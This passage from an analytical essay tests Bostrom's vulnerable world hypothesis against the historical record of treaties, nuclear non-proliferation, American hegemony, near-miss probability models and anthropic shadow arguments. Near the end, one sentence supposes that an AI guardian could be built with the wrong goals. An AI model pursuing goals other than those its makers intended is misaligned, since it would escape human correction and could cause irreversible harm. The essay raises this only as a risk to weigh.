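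*Stalemate in the Anthropocene*, a preprint from March 2026, reviews environmental agreements from 1971 to 2025 and finds persistent gaps in implementation and enforcement. It compares the state of the planet with the agreements' goals, which shows that the agreements fell short but not what would have happened without them. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review, finds that most of the climate policies it examined worked. The median policy reduced emissions by about 5 per cent a year compared with having no policy, though results varied widely. If that is right, governments know how to cut emissions, and the difficulty is getting them to adopt strong enough policies.

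### Which of Bostrom's vulnerabilities the cases test

The record is relevant to the vulnerable world hypothesis only where it resembles the dangers Bostrom describes. Nuclear weapons are the real-world case closest to his Type-2a, the "safe first strike". The best test is the period before the mid-1960s, when the superpowers did not yet both have secure second-strike forces. Bostrom notes that American war plans then leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Neither side struck during the Cuban missile crisis, but the period was short and included few crises as severe.

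Ozone and climate change are the closest cases to Type-2b. Bostrom guesses that a saving of under 1 per cent of income would tempt half the world. The cost of protecting the ozone layer, which governments managed to do, falls below that figure, while the cost of limiting climate change, which they are struggling to do, falls above it. The Montreal Protocol was expected to cost the United States $21 billion over many decades, which was under half of 1 per cent of one year's national output. The UN's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that holding warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent lower than otherwise, before counting the damage avoided. The comparison is loose, because these are costs to whole economies and Bostrom's guess concerned individuals.

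No case from the past 80 years tests what would happen under a Type-1 vulnerability, in which small groups can devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagines a case in which five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could release an agent that kills billions. He thinks civilisation would then probably fall within a few years. The anthrax letters of 2001 came nowhere near that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted nuclear and biological weapons, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 but used a harmless strain. Its failure is better evidence of how hard the weapons were to make than of how well anyone was guarding against them.

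Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, comes closest to the accidents Bostrom calls Type-0. Physicists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Better cooperation between states would not have corrected that error. COVID-19 has no clear place in his typology, which covers technologies and not natural diseases.

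### Cases chosen with hindsight

The seven cases here are famous because people remember treaties that ended in triumph or disaster, so problems that governments solved quietly are missing. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands in 1982, but their overlapping claims in Antarctica have stayed peaceful under a 1959 treaty that bans military bases there. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, which few people noticed. Quiet failures, such as overfishing and the spread of drug-resistant infections, are missing too. Nobody has a complete list, so nobody knows which kind of omission is larger. The seven cases also leave out any civilisation that failed completely, a bias that needs separate treatment.

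Hindsight affects the entries in the table as well as the choice of cases. Replacing CFCs looks cheap now partly because regulation prompted companies to develop substitutes. Some problems may therefore look easy because cooperation made them easier, so a government cannot use a table like this one to judge how hard a new problem will be.

Seven cases also can't establish causes. If each of the six features were high or low at random and had no effect on the result, each would still have a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the two clear successes from the two clear failures, and the chance that at least one would do so is about 55 per cent. The cases are not independent either, since the United States and the Soviet Union were central to four of them. The main reason to have some confidence in the pattern is that the theory of collective action predicts it.

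### What would change the pattern

Governments face two tests soon: the last session of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group in December 2026 and the May 2027 target for the Pandemic Agreement's missing annex. Failing both would strengthen the evidence that governments neglect even fairly cheap precautions. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the pooled evidence to question agreements without enforcement, but still calls a vaccine agreement essential.

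If governments quickly cut emissions from steel and cement while clean methods were still much more expensive, that would suggest the cost of restraint matters less than it appears to. Researchers could test this more fairly by listing problems before knowing the outcomes, then following all of them for several decades.

New technology could also move a problem from one end of the table to the other. Bostrom names biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and AI among the fields that might one day give states a strong incentive to strike first. States would then lose a lot by keeping the rule and gain by breaking it, and in none of the seven cases have they clearly succeeded under those conditions.

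## Whether restraint depended on a dominant power

The United States has been the strongest state for almost all of the time since 1945, and it played a large part in every success so far. If American power produced those successes, they are weaker evidence that states can cooperate without an enforcer, and they may not outlast American dominance.

### Hegemonic stability theory

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the idea its modern form in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country kept the world economy stable. That required a country to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending abroad when private lenders panicked, and supply money in a banking crisis. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States was unwilling to take over.

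Hegemonic stability theory is political scientists' name for the claim that cooperation between states depends on a hegemon, a state strong enough to set rules for others and bear the cost of enforcing them. Robert Gilpin gave a darker version in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), in which the dominant state makes rules that suit itself. Defending those rules grows more expensive while wealth and technology spread to its rivals, and in the past a great war has usually decided which state made the next set of rules.

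A country's size can change the outcome of the ten-country game. Each cut in pollution costs the country that makes it 4 and gives every country 1. Suppose that one country is so large that each cut is worth 5 to it. It gains 1 by cutting, so it will cut whatever the others do. It can also get the other nine to cut by paying them each slightly more than the 3 that a cut loses them, and still gain almost 2 from each of their cuts.

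If the large country declines until each cut is worth only 2.5 to it, it stops paying. But two countries of that size could share each payment and gain 1 apiece. Duncan Snidal argued more generally in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can keep cooperation going, and that a hegemon's decline may help because the next largest states can no longer leave the work to it. The group can still fail if each member waits for another to pay.

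Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that American dominance helped to create the institutions of the post-war economy, but he argued that institutions are easier to keep than to create. They give governments information about one another, a reputation to protect and a regular place to bargain, so each new agreement takes less effort. The system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the 1970s as American economic dominance shrank, but governments kept most of the trade rules.

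### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is the best test of these theories, because the United States has worked at it for most of the nuclear age. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. *Durable institution under fire* notes that diplomats in the 1960s also expected many more nuclear states, and that over 30 have explored the option. Nine have nuclear weapons today. These comparisons exaggerate how much proliferation was prevented, though, because the forecasts tended to assume that states able to build a bomb would want one, and exploring the option could mean little more than a feasibility study.

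The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

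Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that keeping nuclear weapons from both allies and enemies was as lasting an American aim as containing communism or opening markets. He sorts the methods into legal measures such as treaties, coercive measures such as sanctions, and assurances such as alliances, which reduced other states' need for nuclear weapons. He thinks many more states might have nuclear weapons without these methods.

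The scholars who reviewed Gavin's article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) found it largely persuasive, but the historian Leopoldo Nuti pointed out that in the late 1950s the United States was sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, sometimes with dangerously weak control over them. He thinks Washington put non-proliferation first only once the Soviet Union could strike American territory. Washington also relaxed its opposition to Pakistan's programme when it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said of the American objections that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Julia Macdonald added that if alliances, troops, civilian reactors and shared weapons all count as non-proliferation policy, it is hard to see what would not count.

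The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty rested on a bargain among most states and on coercion of the few that still wanted the bomb. Only the superpowers could coerce them, and neither wanted to strain its own alliances while the other did nothing.

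A hypothetical example illustrates why restraint needed both willing compliance and cooperation between the superpowers. Suppose 30 states could build a bomb, stopping each one takes 3 units of effort, and a working treaty is worth 10 units to each superpower. Forcing all 30 to comply would take 90 units, so nobody would try. If 25 comply willingly, stopping the other five takes 15 units, which is too much for one superpower but worthwhile for two that split the effort at 7.5 each.

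Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They also compiled data on how the two countries reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found that the reactions fitted their theory. The superpowers cooperated in this way in 1977, when the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test followed.

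Coe and Vaynman infer that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. They attribute the superpowers' change of policy to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the Americans and China for the Soviets. Nuti thinks Moscow worried more about West Germany. On either account, the superpowers' cooperation looks more like the work of Snidal's small group of states than of a single dominant power.

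American sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that this record is misleading. He argues that after Congress made sanctions credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection no longer started programmes, and only those with little to lose from sanctions went ahead. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions leads 15 to drop the idea. If sanctions then stop one of the other five, they have worked in only a fifth of the cases where they were imposed, but the policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

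Miller supports this with case history and statistics on which states started programmes. His argument is convincing for states such as South Korea, which in 1976 cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington made clear that the alliance was at risk. It is less certain for the rest, because states that depend on the United States often have its protection too, and so need a bomb less.

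*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when the states that sell nuclear technology act as a cartel, and that rivalry between great powers makes a cartel harder to sustain. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters responded by agreeing on common restrictions.

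### States that did not want the bomb

Many governments had their own reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who rely on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes that would frighten both away. Argentina and Brazil are the best evidence that rivals can agree on restraint themselves. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. As civilian governments replaced military ones, the two countries opened their nuclear sites to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. American pressure seems to have had little to do with their agreement.

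Gibbons (2021) gives more weight to norms, suggesting that the NPT's greatest success may be a strong norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. She observes that the governments that tried in recent decades (North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran) broke other international norms too. But these governments also have few ties to the United States, so Miller's theory would explain the pattern equally well.

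Kaplow (2014) offers a theory closer to Keohane's, in which states decide whether to keep an agreement by how well it has worked so far, especially when each state's restraint depends on the others'. Early enforcement could then have lasting effects, because a good record would persuade governments to keep the agreement even after nobody was threatening them. Enforcement has also been uneven. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcing states consider which nuclear agreements a violator has joined when judging whether punishment would change its behaviour.

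Most states would probably not have built nuclear weapons even without outside pressure. That pressure mattered for a smaller group that was both able and tempted to build them, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. This group may have been decisive, because if they had built nuclear weapons, their neighbours would have had a reason to do the same.

### Bombing Iran's programme

The United States has also used force. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three of them on 22 June.

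The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years. They also left outsiders knowing much less about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, UN sanctions returned in September, and in November inspectors still could not say where the uranium was. The attacks did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon.

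A theory by the political scientists Bas and Coe fits part of this history. They argue that a deal to stop a weapons programme is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict, and that deals come either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, and the threat of immediate attack enforces them. The 2015 agreement with Iran looks like a late deal, but the United States, its enforcer, abandoned it while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

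The longer-term effect on other governments may matter more than the damage. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources that Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret weapons programme after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Governments can also compare Iran and Libya with North Korea, which has the bomb and has not been invaded. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and its ruler fell to a NATO-backed rebellion in 2011.

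### American power and the long peace

American power could also explain some of the peace between states since 1945. American alliances gave West Germany and Japan a reason not to rearm on their own, and American troops in Europe reassured France about Germany. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead after the Soviet collapse that no other state had reason to compete for first place, which removed a common cause of great wars.

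The main difficulty with crediting American dominance is that the great powers also avoided war with one another for more than four decades before 1991, while the United States had an equal in nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war explains Soviet restraint in those years better than American dominance does. Christopher Fettweis, a sceptic about American hegemony, has also pointed out that the United States cut its military spending sharply in the 1990s without setting off new wars between great powers.

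A dominant power also starts wars. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, which did little to strengthen the norm against aggression.

Where American protection keeps the peace, it does so partly through the threat of a far worse war. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, thinks American influence may have prevented a Chinese move against Taiwan, but also cites a Taiwan war game in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in large-scale nuclear exchanges. We can't infer from the players' choices how likely such a war is, but they suggest how much damage it could do if deterrence failed.

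American power probably explains a good deal of the peace among America's allies and some of the decline in conquest. It explains much less of the peace between the nuclear rivals, which matters most for civilisation.

### What the American retreat can show so soon

In 2025 and 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the WHO and several other arrangements. If cooperation depended on a dominant power, it should now decay, whereas Keohane's view implies that the institutions should mostly carry on. So far the evidence slightly favours Keohane. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement and replaced part of the American funding, and only Argentina has announced that it will follow the United States out.

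The US departure is a weak test of whether restraint depended on a dominant power. The United States never enforced the climate treaties or WHO's rules, so its departure removes money and influence more than enforcement. Other governments may also be waiting to see whether the next president rejoins, as President Biden did in 2021. And institutions can decline for years before anyone notices.

Non-proliferation would be a better test, but it will take longer. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the international, domestic and normative foundations of American non-proliferation policy are eroding, so Washington will have to "pay more" for deals. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026), from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, warns that a three-way arms race with China and Russia would undermine the old nuclear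 cooperation. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about seven in ten people want the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945, counting South Africa, which gave its weapons up. That is about one every eight years. If new nuclear states appeared at random at that rate, the chance of none in two years would be about 78 per cent. If the American retreat had doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 61 per cent, so two years without a new nuclear state are almost no evidence on whether the retreat has sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

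### What follows if a hegemon was needed

If states restrained themselves only because the United States made them, the incapacity premise looks stronger. Cooperation would then depend on an unusual distribution of power that may be ending, and defenders of a guardian could argue that the record shows little more than that enforcement works.

But the enforcer was a state with limited power and mixed motives. It ignored some violations, needed Soviet help, and failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Enforcement worked as well as it did because most governments complied willingly. A system that needs only occasional policing by one or two of its own members is still a system of separate states, which is unreliable according to the incapacity premise.

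American dominance was not enough to produce cooperation. The United States was at its most dominant between 1991 and the early 2000s, and in those years it rejected the Kyoto Protocol and the inspection protocol for biological weapons. In the ozone case, the treaty's members imposed the trade limits together. Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals without a stronger state to force them.

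Bostrom allows that a single superpower could take the place of a world government if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. The United States has not had that power over Russia or China since they acquired nuclear arsenals. The record therefore contains no hegemon as strong as Bostrom requires, though a weaker one was often sufficient for ordinary dangers.

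### Craig and Deudney on mutual restraint

The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks states could remove the nuclear danger without any ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he proposed that they bind one another through strong arms control institutions with divided powers. He rejects a world state because it might kill or oppress people who would have nowhere to escape to. He also thinks it unnecessary, since a world government would have no foreign enemies and would not need an army to fight them.

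Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, replies that such an order would amount to American rule. He asks who would run the inspections and punish cheats. Deudney wants the order to be liberal, and Craig thinks only the United States could lead a liberal one. Craig argues that Russia and China would refuse to join. An order without them would leave the danger in place and have to stay heavily armed against them, which is roughly the present situation.

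Craig's main evidence is the first attempt at international control of atomic technology. In 1946 American officials drew up a plan to hand atomic materials and knowledge gradually to a UN agency. President Truman feared Soviet cheating, so the version that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN let the United States keep its bombs until inspection was complete and denied the Soviet Union a veto over punishment. Stalin could expect Americans to dominate the agency, and he refused. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough.

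Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons could reassure everyone, and that the nuclear powers would have to create it by compromise. His own history makes this hard to believe, because governments that refused to trust an inspection agency would have at least as much reason to distrust a world army. Deudney made this point in a 2019 reply that Lewis-Jones quotes, calling it "far more likely" that states would agree to verified reductions than that they would give a central body decisive military power.

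Deudney's later chapter, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes an order that looks less like American rule. States would dismantle all deployed nuclear weapons, stop making plutonium and shrink their stocks of bomb material, which he says would fit in a school gymnasium. Each state would keep the means to rebuild some weapons at heavily defended sites, which would be alike in every country and open to the others' monitors. States could withdraw from the arrangement. He also considers having a global guardian force hold the last weapons, but expects nuclear states to resist this strenuously.

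This design gives a better answer than *Bounding Power* did to Craig's question about who would be in charge, because nobody holds weapons that the others lack. States would still fear cheating, since a state with a few hidden bombs would have a great advantage over those that needed weeks to rebuild theirs. The defended sites are meant to reduce that advantage, but nobody has tested whether governments would trust them.

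Craig seems right that complete disarmament would need more trust or more force than states have ever managed. He is less convincing if the aim is to limit the danger. The superpowers inspected each other's missiles on equal terms, and they created the NPT together even though the Soviet Union was a dictatorship hostile to the United States, so neither arrangement was American rule. The NPT is still in force, but the missile inspections have ended, and China has not agreed to similar ones.

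## Whether a good record matters when one failure cannot be undone

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, and states have cut the number of warheads by more than four fifths. But a single unrecoverable failure would leave civilisation unable to learn from the mistake and try again. A good record is reassuring only if it shows that the risk each year is very small, because even a small yearly risk adds up over time.

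### How a small annual risk adds up

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Annual risk | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, about nine decades in ten would pass without one. Most officials who managed the danger for ten years would retire thinking that the system worked, but a catastrophe within a century would still be more likely than not.

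A catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run only if the annual risk doesn't fall fast enough. If an annual risk of 1 per cent halved every 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 51 per cent. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent and also halved every 50 years, the chance would be about 7 per cent. Whether states are getting better at managing a danger can therefore matter as much as how well they manage it now.

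### What 81 years without nuclear use can establish

If the risk of nuclear use were a constant 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of going 81 years without it would be only about 5 per cent, since (1 − 0.036)^81 ≈ 0.05. The record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a constant risk above 3.6 per cent a year. This is little comfort, because a risk of 3.6 per cent would make nuclear use within a century about 97 per cent likely.

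If an event has not happened in *n* trials, a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 81 years without nuclear use, that gives a chance of 1/83 for the next year, or about 1.2 per cent. The same reasoning gives a 55 per cent chance of nuclear use in the next hundred years. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, which few people would have believed in 1945. A common alternative, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, halves the one-year estimate to 0.6 per cent.

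The record is still some evidence that the risk is lower. Someone who in 1945 thought that annual risks of nuclear use of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally plausible should now think the lower figure about 68 per cent likely to be right. That reduces their estimate of the chance of nuclear use over the next century from 36 per cent to 27 per cent. But ruling out an annual risk of 0.1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without nuclear use, so the nuclear age has been too short to show that the danger is that small.

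A nuclear weapon could also be used without devastating civilisation. A single weapon fired at sea would end the record of non-use and might kill a few hundred people. If one use in ten led to devastation, Laplace's 1.2 per cent annual chance of use would mean a 0.12 per cent annual chance of devastation, or about 11 per cent over a century. The one in ten is a guess, because nuclear weapons have been used in war only when one country had them and nobody could retaliate.

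### What near misses add

One way to get more out of a short record is to study the events that might have led to nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 such incidents and sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. Their model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and strikes first anyway. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

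λT × PT + λF × PF

Here λT is how often threats arise that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and PT is the chance that such a threat provokes one. λF and PF are the same quantities for false beliefs about an attack. All four rise in a crisis, which is one reason the annual risk is not constant.

Baum and colleagues decline to put a number on the total, since they think it would take too much guesswork. They do describe an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, for a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman multiplied four numbers:

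1. The rate of events that could start such a crisis, 0.06 a year, from three events in about 50 years.
2. The chance that such an event becomes a crisis, one in three, since one of the three did.
3. The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 10 and 50 per cent.
4. The chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war, also between 10 and 50 per cent.

The result is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, or between 2 and 39 per cent a century. The 25-fold annual range comes entirely from the last two numbers, for which there is no historical record. The first two are also uncertain, since Baum and colleagues point out that there could have been one starting event, or five, if history had gone slightly differently.

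Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied the same method to false alarms. (The lead author is the risk analyst Anthony Barrett, not the economist Scott Barrett.) In their model, an alarm must pass through three successive conferences in the American chain of command before anyone can launch, and the last conference briefs the president. The chances of passing each conference multiply, so doubling all three makes the risk eight times as high. Barrett and colleagues say in a supplement that little public data exists on how often the real conferences have met.

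Their estimates ran as high as 7 per cent a year, and the clean record is a useful check on that figure. The supplement assumes that the present warning procedures date from about 1975. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of no war between then and 2026 would be under 3 per cent, so the top of the range is very probably too high.

The number of near misses alone shows very little about the risk of war. If 60 incidents occurred in 81 years and none led to war, the record rules out an average chance of war above about 4.9 per cent per incident. Over the whole period, that comes to 3.6 per cent a year, the same limit we get from counting the years alone. Near misses improve the estimate only if there is independent evidence of how close each one came to war, which is what Tertrais and the Chatham House researchers disagree about.

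Bostrom notes that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. The lower figure equals the total risk from a steady 0.5 per cent a year over 81 years. Kennedy knew more than most historians about the decisions he faced, but he didn't know what the Soviet leaders would have done.

The models are more useful for showing what governments could change. Halving any one of Hellman's four numbers would halve the risk, whatever its true level.

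### Can survivors trust a clean record?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a clean record tells people even less than this, because nobody would be alive to notice a record that included human extinction. They conclude that people who estimate risks from the past will underestimate the most destructive ones.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. If the chance of such an eruption over some long period is 50 per cent, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent,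 too low by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past is no guide at all to events that would certainly kill everyone.

They were writing mainly about natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a blog post that disputes the argument, describes how people apply it to the Cold War. In that version, even if nuclear war had wiped out humanity in 99 per cent of possible worlds, anyone alive today would still be in a world where it had not.

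The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't hurt her. Both study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Only Jill could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. But what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had, and Jack and Jill have the same evidence about volcanoes. If Jill may conclude that eruptions are about as common as the record suggests, so may Jack.

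On this view, the 5.5 is calculated correctly, but it is what survivors would see if the risk were known to be 50 per cent. Real survivors don't know the risk, and their survival is itself evidence that it is low. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and 1,000 safe ones, where the chance is 90 per cent. People will survive on about 100 dangerous planets and 900 safe ones, so a survivor who can't tell which kind of planet he lives on should think it is probably a safe one. Thomas shows that this effect exactly offsets the one that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

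His argument depends on how people should reason when the event they are studying also affects how many people exist, which is disputed. Some philosophers favour the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which a person should reason as if drawn at random from everyone in some relevant group. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* works through a Cold War example on that assumption, in which a person who starts out 50 per cent confident that the risk was high ends up at 1.1 per cent. An anthropic shadow can still arise if the universe is so large that some survivors are bound to exist, and if people compare themselves only with others who live at the same stage of history. Those assumptions are very specific grounds for discarding 81 years of evidence, and Thomas's view seems more reasonable.

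The size of the possible error also matters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for the anthropic shadow when estimating how often a cosmic disaster destroys planets. They relied on Earth having formed fairly late, which would be surprising if such disasters were common. They estimated that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that the ordinary method would have given 4.5 billion, so the shadow changed the estimate by less than a factor of two.

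The fact that survivors compiled the record would matter even less for the dangers Bostrom has in mind. A war that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to remember it. If Q in the formula is 0.85, the past understates the risk by a factor of at most 1.18, even if Ćirković and colleagues are right. The record since 1945 is still weak evidence, because it is short.

### Bostrom's timing argument

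Annual risks describe dangers that already exist, but Bostrom also worries about new ones. He argues that states that eventually cooperate well enough may still be too slow. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. Countries that hold out for better terms, or face opposition at home, can delay the process for decades, and by the time one of them agrees, another may have changed its mind. The time between a danger becoming obvious and the date by which protection must be in place could be short. Bostrom says it could even be negative, for instance if people could deny the danger until it was too late.

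His shortest warning time, "hours or days", applies to surveillance within states, not treaties between them. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. A government would then have to start monitoring its population almost at once, too soon to build a surveillance system from scratch.

The seven cases show how much warning governments had and how long they took to act. The dates are approximate because it is seldom clear when a warning became impossible to ignore.

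| Case | Warning | Response | Delay | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between states | Iraq invades Kuwait, August 1990 | A coalition drives Iraq out, February 1991 | 7 months | Iraq occupied Kuwait |
| Nuclear non-use | Kennedy learns of the missiles in Cuba, 16 October 1962 | Agreement to remove them, 28 October | 12 days | The B-59 incident, among others |
| Arms control | First Soviet nuclear test, 1949 | SALT I, 1972 | 23 years | Stockpiles grew from hundreds of warheads to about 40,000 |
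| Biological weapons | Japanese attacks in China, about 1940 | The Convention opens for signature, 1972 | 32 years | Several states built germ weapons |
| Ozone layer | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | The Antarctic ozone hole formed |
| Climate change | First report of the UN's scientific panel, 1990 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 7 years | Emissions kept rising, and still did after Kyoto |
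| COVID-19 | WHO learns of the outbreak, 31 December 2019 | Most governments act, March 2020 | About 10 weeks | The virus reached 114 countries |

Bostrom's "decades" fairly describes how long new agreements have taken. Governments avoided disaster over ozone despite the delay because CFCs do their damage slowly. They acted much faster when they could use existing forces and channels, as in Cuba and Kuwait, and when few of them had to agree. In the autumn of 1991, Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush's promise to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. But COVID-19 spread faster than governments responded, even though rules for reporting outbreaks were already in force.

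Optimists could reply that governments were slow because the dangers were not great enough to hurry them, and that they would act faster against a worse one. Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". COVID-19 supports his view, since most countries did not respond quickly even though the danger was large and spread fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis is some evidence for the optimists, but two leaders could settle it between them.

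None of the cases involved a wholly new technology that left only days to respond. The closest were the false alarms, when officers had minutes. They had no time to set anything up, so they depended on existing safeguards, such as a second set of radars. The timing argument therefore strongly supports preparing in advance. Treaties can do some of this preparation, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedules show.

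A guardian would also have to exist before the danger appeared. Governments that can't negotiate a treaty in a few days can't set up a ruler over themselves that quickly either, unless one country is already strong enough to impose one.

### The same standard for a guardian

Anyone who counts small annual risks against states has to count the guardian's risks too. Setting one up might fail irreversibly. The makers of an AI guardian might give it the wrong goals, or a faction might permanently capture a world government.

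Suppose that installing a guardian carries a one-off 10 per cent chance of unrecoverable failure, and that a guardian which works then removes all other risk. Without a guardian, the cumulative chance of such a failure grows each year and reaches 10 per cent after *T* years, where (1 − p)^T = 0.9 and p is the annual chance. Over longer periods, the guardian lowers the total risk. The table gives *T* for different assumptions.

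| Chance that installing the guardian fails | States' annual risk 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 1,054 years | 105 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 6,931 years | 693 years | 69 years |

Whether a guardian is worth the risk depends heavily on how far ahead people look. If the risk of irreversible failure without one is 0.1 per cent a year, it comes to 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. A guardian that carries a 10 per cent risk is therefore a bad choice for someone who cares only about the next 50 years, but it greatly reduces the risk over 1,000 years.

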